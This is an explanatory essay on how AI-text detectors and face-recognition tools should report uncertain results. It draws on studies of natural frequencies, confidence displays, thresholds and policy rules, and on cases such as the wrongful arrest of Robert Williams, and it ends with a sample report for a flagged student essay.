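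Readers don't necessarily notice which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages, compared with almost 30% from counts, yet people rated the two formats about equally useful. A company that asks customers which report they prefer could therefore choose the worse one. Professionals misread percentages too. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 86 physicians and students eight problems in percentages. Between 65% and 93% got each one wrong, often confidently, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students.

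Training adds to the effect of counts. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) tested 577 medical students before and after a one-hour class on turning percentages into counts. Correct answers rose from 36% to 64% on a question given in percentages and from 68% to 89% on one already given in counts. One question was about mushrooms and the other about choir singers, so part of the gap between formats may come from one puzzle being easier. An hour of training is feasible for a university hearing panel but not for a newspaper's readers.

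These experiments asked people to work out the answer, but a detector's report could print it. Printing it should help far more people than the 24% who can do the sum, although the researchers didn't test this. The company or university would have to choose the counts carefully, because some mislead. "The detector flags 90 of 100 AI-written essays and 1 of 100 human-written ones" sounds like a natural frequency, but it compares two groups of equal size. A reader who divides 90 by 91 gets 99% and makes the same mistake as the dean who turned a 1% false positive rate into near certainty.

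Counts also work badly when there are two tests, as when someone runs an essay through a second detector. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) described the same medical test to 329 students in counts and in odds. For one positive result, 36% answered correctly with counts and 22% with odds. For two positive results, 5% answered correctly with counts and 11% with odds. Students also rated the test as more accurate with the odds version, in which a positive result made infection "eightfold" more likely. Software should multiply the odds for the two results itself, and only if someone has checked that the two detectors don't make the same mistakes.

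### Asking for the base rate

A detector company can't print "90 of 99" without knowing how many of a customer's essays AI wrote. It could instead let the reader enter the base rate in a box or slider and watch the count change. The closest experimental evidence for this is *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, in which people who could move cards representing the problem's numbers reasoned better than those who couldn't, without any training. The company could also draw the counts, for example as 99 small pages with 9 shaded, but *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, found mixed results for pictures.

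The drawback of a slider is that an accuser can move it to 50% and a student's lawyer can move it to 1%. A university could avoid this by estimating the base rate once, before any case arises, from the share of essays that the detector flags in a routine scan:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and flags 9.9% of a term's essays overall, the estimated share written by AI is (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 10%. The estimate depends on both error rates being right for that university's essays, so the report should also show how it changes with lower and higher error rates.

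### Confidence numbers

Many designers have tried showing people how sure the AI is. Experiments on these displays give different results depending on whether they measure trust (how readily people follow the AI) or accuracy (how often the final decision is right).

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After guessing, half of them saw an AI's answer, and the others had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. Half of each group also saw the AI's confidence, shown as how often it was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. The confidence was well calibrated, so it was sensible that people who saw it switched to the AI's answer more often when it was above 80%. Their final answers were still no more accurate.

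Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI was unsure about the same people that the participants found hard to judge. When its confidence was low, the participants had no better judgment of their own to use, and when it was high, they usually agreed with it already. The same may happen with essays. Instructors and detectors will both struggle to judge a short, formulaic answer, so an instructor who sees "55%" has a reason to be careful but no better evidence.

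Calibrating a score doesn't necessarily change how people act on it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people predictions about whether borrowers would repay loans. Correcting an overconfident model's probabilities changed neither the trust people reported nor how closely their decisions followed the predictions. Decisions did follow the predictions more closely when the researchers also exaggerated the corrected probabilities, to offset people's tendency to treat a 90% chance as if it were smaller.

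That exaggeration would be dangerous in a public dispute. The paper's formula displays a true probability of 90% as about 99.8%. The higher number might help someone planning a picnic make a better decision, but a newspaper would quote "99.8%" as the chance that an author cheated. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the model, but following it more closely is only an improvement when the model is right.

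People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they find out whether their judgments of it were right. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct, based only on its stated confidence. Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use it properly. As in Behzad's experiment, participants found out after every round whether they had been right, but members of a misconduct panel rarely do.

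Showing users low confidence may affect them more than showing high confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI's top probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. Above 90%, their trust did not rise significantly, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase.

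The paper also reports that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which it treats as a sign of overreliance. That result is doubtful, because the same table lists a much larger drop for low confidence, 8.7 points, but marks it as far from significant, which suggests a misprint. All the clinicians also saw the displays in the same order, so the effects of the displays can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness.

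There is better evidence that a confidence number changes how much people rely on an AI than that it makes their decisions more accurate. Many people also don't know what the number measures, as the interviews with chatbot users showed, so a bare "98%" is a poor choice for a report that strangers will read.

### Words in place of numbers

OpenAI tried words in January 2023, when it released a free detector for AI-written text. The detector calculated a probability but showed only one of five labels:

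| Probability the software calculated | Label the user saw |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Very unlikely AI-generated |
| 10% to 45% | Unlikely AI-generated |
| 45% to 90% | Unclear if it is AI-generated |
| 90% to 98% | Possibly AI-generated |
| Above 98% | Likely AI-generated |

OpenAI's detector reported results with labels that were more cautious than its calculated probabilities. A probability of 97% appeared as "possibly", which discouraged people from quoting it as near certainty. OpenAI also required at least 1,000 characters of text and told users not to base a decision mainly on the detector.

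Even so, the strongest label, "likely AI-generated," was too strong. In OpenAI's test on difficult English texts, the detector gave that label to 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would label 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones, so fewer than a quarter of the labeled essays would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy."

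Verbal labels are easier to remember than probabilities and harder to misquote, but readers disagree about what "likely" means, and a company can use the word without measuring how often the label is right. GPTZero now gives an error rate with each of its confidence phrases, which reduces both problems.

### "Inconclusive" and hidden scores

A detector can also use two thresholds instead of one and label any score between them "inconclusive". AI or Not eventually gave this result for the disputed war photograph. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for the university's 1,000 essays.

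| Result | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 70 | 1 | 99% |
| Inconclusive | 25 | 44 | 36% |
| Human | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

Only one honest student gets an "AI" result here, but 25 of the 100 AI-written essays get an "inconclusive" one. An "inconclusive" result still raises the chance that AI wrote an essay from 10% to 36%, which might justify asking for drafts but not much more. A seller could also mislead buyers by leaving out the inconclusive results and advertising an accuracy of 99.4%, although the detector gave a correct answer for only 92.5% of the essays.

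Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%. This keeps instructors from building a case on the scores that Turnitin found least reliable. But a student could paste 500 words from a chatbot into a 3,000-word essay, about 17% of the text, and the instructor would see no percentage. An instructor who knows the system can still tell that an asterisk means the software flagged something, because an essay with nothing flagged shows 0%.

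### Highlighted passages

Highlighting the words that contributed most to a detector's result gives readers something to check. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) describes a detector that does this so that teachers and fact-checkers can weigh those words against their own judgment. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes one that lists the features that suggest AI separately from those that suggest a person, which shows whether the evidence was one-sided. Users can also see an adjusted score with selected features subtracted, beside a caveat that this is not what the model would have predicted without them.

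*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) criticizes the major detectors for giving users a score as a verdict and presents a tool that points to specific evidence instead. It argues that people would have been more forgiving of detectors that flagged the US Constitution if the software had explained that it recognized the text.

Highlighted words influenced the software's score, but that doesn't show that a chatbot wrote them. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. A teacher who sees "moreover" in red may find an accusation of AI use more convincing, although thousands of students use the word.

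Experiments on explanations partly support this worry. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult task were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. When explanations were added, accuracy was 49%, but people were more confident in their decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, but the quality of the explanation made a substantial difference. In a misconduct case, highlights are probably most useful as a list of questions for the student. An instructor can ask how a highlighted paragraph came about, and the answer will be evidence that doesn't come from the software.

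### Amazon's 80% setting

What a display shows also depends on a threshold, and most users never change the default. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, using the default threshold, at which the software reported any pair that scored 80 or more out of 100. The software matched 28 members with mugshots of other people. Nearly 40% of those 28 were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

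The test involved more than 13 million comparisons, and the software was wrong about only two in every million. But it wrongly matched 5% of the people searched for, because it compared each of them with 25,000 faces. A police department that quoted the error rate per comparison would make the tool sound thousands of times safer than it was for someone whose picture an officer had uploaded.

Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for recognizing things like hot dogs and chairs, and that police should use at least 95%. It soon raised its recommendation to 99% and reported no false matches at that setting when it compared members of Congress with 850,000 faces. Amazon's criticism of the 80% setting was fair, and it showed how much the result depended on that one number. But Amazon had chosen 80% as the default, and it didn't state how many true matches police would miss at 99%.

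Users can ignore a manual's advice. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon had presented as a model customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't use a confidence threshold. Its deputies got the five closest faces for every search, however weak the resemblance. A list like that has no misleading percentage, but it always produces suspects, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database.

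AI-text detectors have the same problem with defaults. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, a language most developers never considered. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human-written passages, and the public tool Fakespot flagged 25.5%. Resetting the threshold on human-written Kazakh text brought the false positive rate of some simpler detectors to between 0.6% and 1.4% on new passages, although they then missed much of the AI text. When the public detectors were set to flag 1% of human writing, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI-written passages, so a flag would have been almost no evidence that AI wrote a passage.

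### "An investigative lead only"

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry picture from the security video through face-recognition software, and the search returned an old driver's license photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. According to The New Yorker, it was ninth on a list of 243 pictures. The state police sent his name to Detroit in a report marked in bold capitals as "not a positive identification", "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest.

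Detroit detectives showed a security contractor a lineup of six photographs, and she picked Williams's. She had seen the thief only in the same video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture from the video beside his face to show that it wasn't him. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

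The disclaimer was accurate, clear and prominent, so better wording would probably not have helped. It said that the detectives needed more evidence, and they thought the lineup was that evidence. But the software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing faces with the same video, so her choice was another judgment of the same resemblance. Printing "9th of 243" beside his photograph might have done more, because it would have reminded the detectives that the software had ranked eight other pictures higher.

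Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules for its police:

- Officers may not arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a lineup because of a face-recognition result unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
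- It must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The lineup rule is the most important because it bars the step by which the detectives turned a lead into an identification. Two other Black residents of Detroit, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, had been wrongly arrested after face-recognition searches.

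The agreement binds only Detroit, and the same sequence of events has occurred elsewhere. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had used face recognition to identify people and then arrested them without finding independent evidence, in most cases contrary to the departments' own policies. One police report called such a result a "100% match." In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search and a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. He spent more than two days in jail, and the charge was dismissed in July.

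### Rules about what a score can do

Detroit's agreement changes what officers may do with a result, but not how the result is displayed. Universities, courts and publishers can adopt similar rules. The most common is that nobody may be punished on the basis of a score alone, which can prevent punishments even though it doesn't always prevent accusations. At Washington State, a third of AI cases failed at the hearing boards because the detector result was the only evidence. Those students still went through a hearing, so the rule would work better if instructors needed other evidence before reporting anyone.

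If a rule requires other evidence to support a flag, some students who used AI will escape because they left no other trace. The rule helps most when the detector is weak or the base rate is low, and its benefit depends on the other evidence being independent of the flag. Suppose a flag has put the odds of AI use at 10 to 1, and the student can't explain the essay's argument. If that inability is five times as common among students who copied from a chatbot as among those who wrote their own work, the odds rise to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends reviewing drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation, and treating the detector's output as weak evidence alongside them.

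Hao argues that the whole institution should agree on such rules instead of leaving them to each instructor. Otherwise, one student could get a conversation and another a failing grade for the same score in different courses.

Requiring sellers to disclose error rates would make both displays and rules more useful. The US Federal Trade Commission took a step in this direction with Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for a detector that was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text. The commission's order, final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email customers about the order.

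The order covers false claims, so it doesn't require Workado or its competitors to publish a false positive rate. A detector truthfully advertised as 98% accurate, based on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, could have wrongly flagged 4% of the human texts and missed none of the AI ones, or flagged no human texts and missed 4% of the AI ones. Buyers would see the same advertisement in both cases. Universities can get the missing figures by requiring them in the contract, or by testing the detector on their own students' old essays.

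Display changes and rules also fail in different ways. A good display can't make a busy detective look for more evidence. A rule against relying on a score alone doesn't specify how much weight a panel should give the score once there is other evidence, and a panel told only that detectors are unreliable might ignore a flag that is right 91% of the time.

### A report for one flagged essay

The following report is for an invented student at the university in the example. It gives the result without a percentage, so nobody can mistake a share of the text for a probability. It includes counts already calculated for three base rates, with the evidence that doesn't come from software on the same page. The student and the instructor receive it at the same time.

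> The AI-writing software flagged essay 4127, from first-year history, because it resembles AI-written text more closely than the limit the university set before the term began. This result alone doesn't show who wrote the essay or whether the student broke a rule. We checked the complete essay, 1,450 words without quotations or bibliography, as we did every essay in the course, and we used no other detector. We estimate that AI wrote 100 of every 1,000 essays in this course, in which case the software would flag 90 of those and 9 that students wrote. If AI wrote 20, it would flag 18 of those and 10 by students, and if AI wrote 400, it would flag 360 of those and 6 by students. These figures come from tests in which the software flagged 50 of 5,000 essays that our students wrote before November 2022, and 450 of 500 that chatbots wrote on the same questions. It also flagged 8 of 600 older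 essays by students writing in a second language, but that group is small, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.6%. We haven't measured how often the software flags essays that a student wrote and then corrected with AI, which this course allows for grammar. Paragraphs 3 and 6 contributed most to the result and are worth asking about, though the student may have written them without help. Before any report of misconduct, the instructor must record any drafts, notes or version history, the student's explanation of how they wrote the essay, which sources were checked and whether they exist, and a comparison with the student's earlier work. If that record contains no independent evidence of misconduct, the instructor must close the case. The student may ask for the software's name and version, the exact text we submitted and the test results behind this report.
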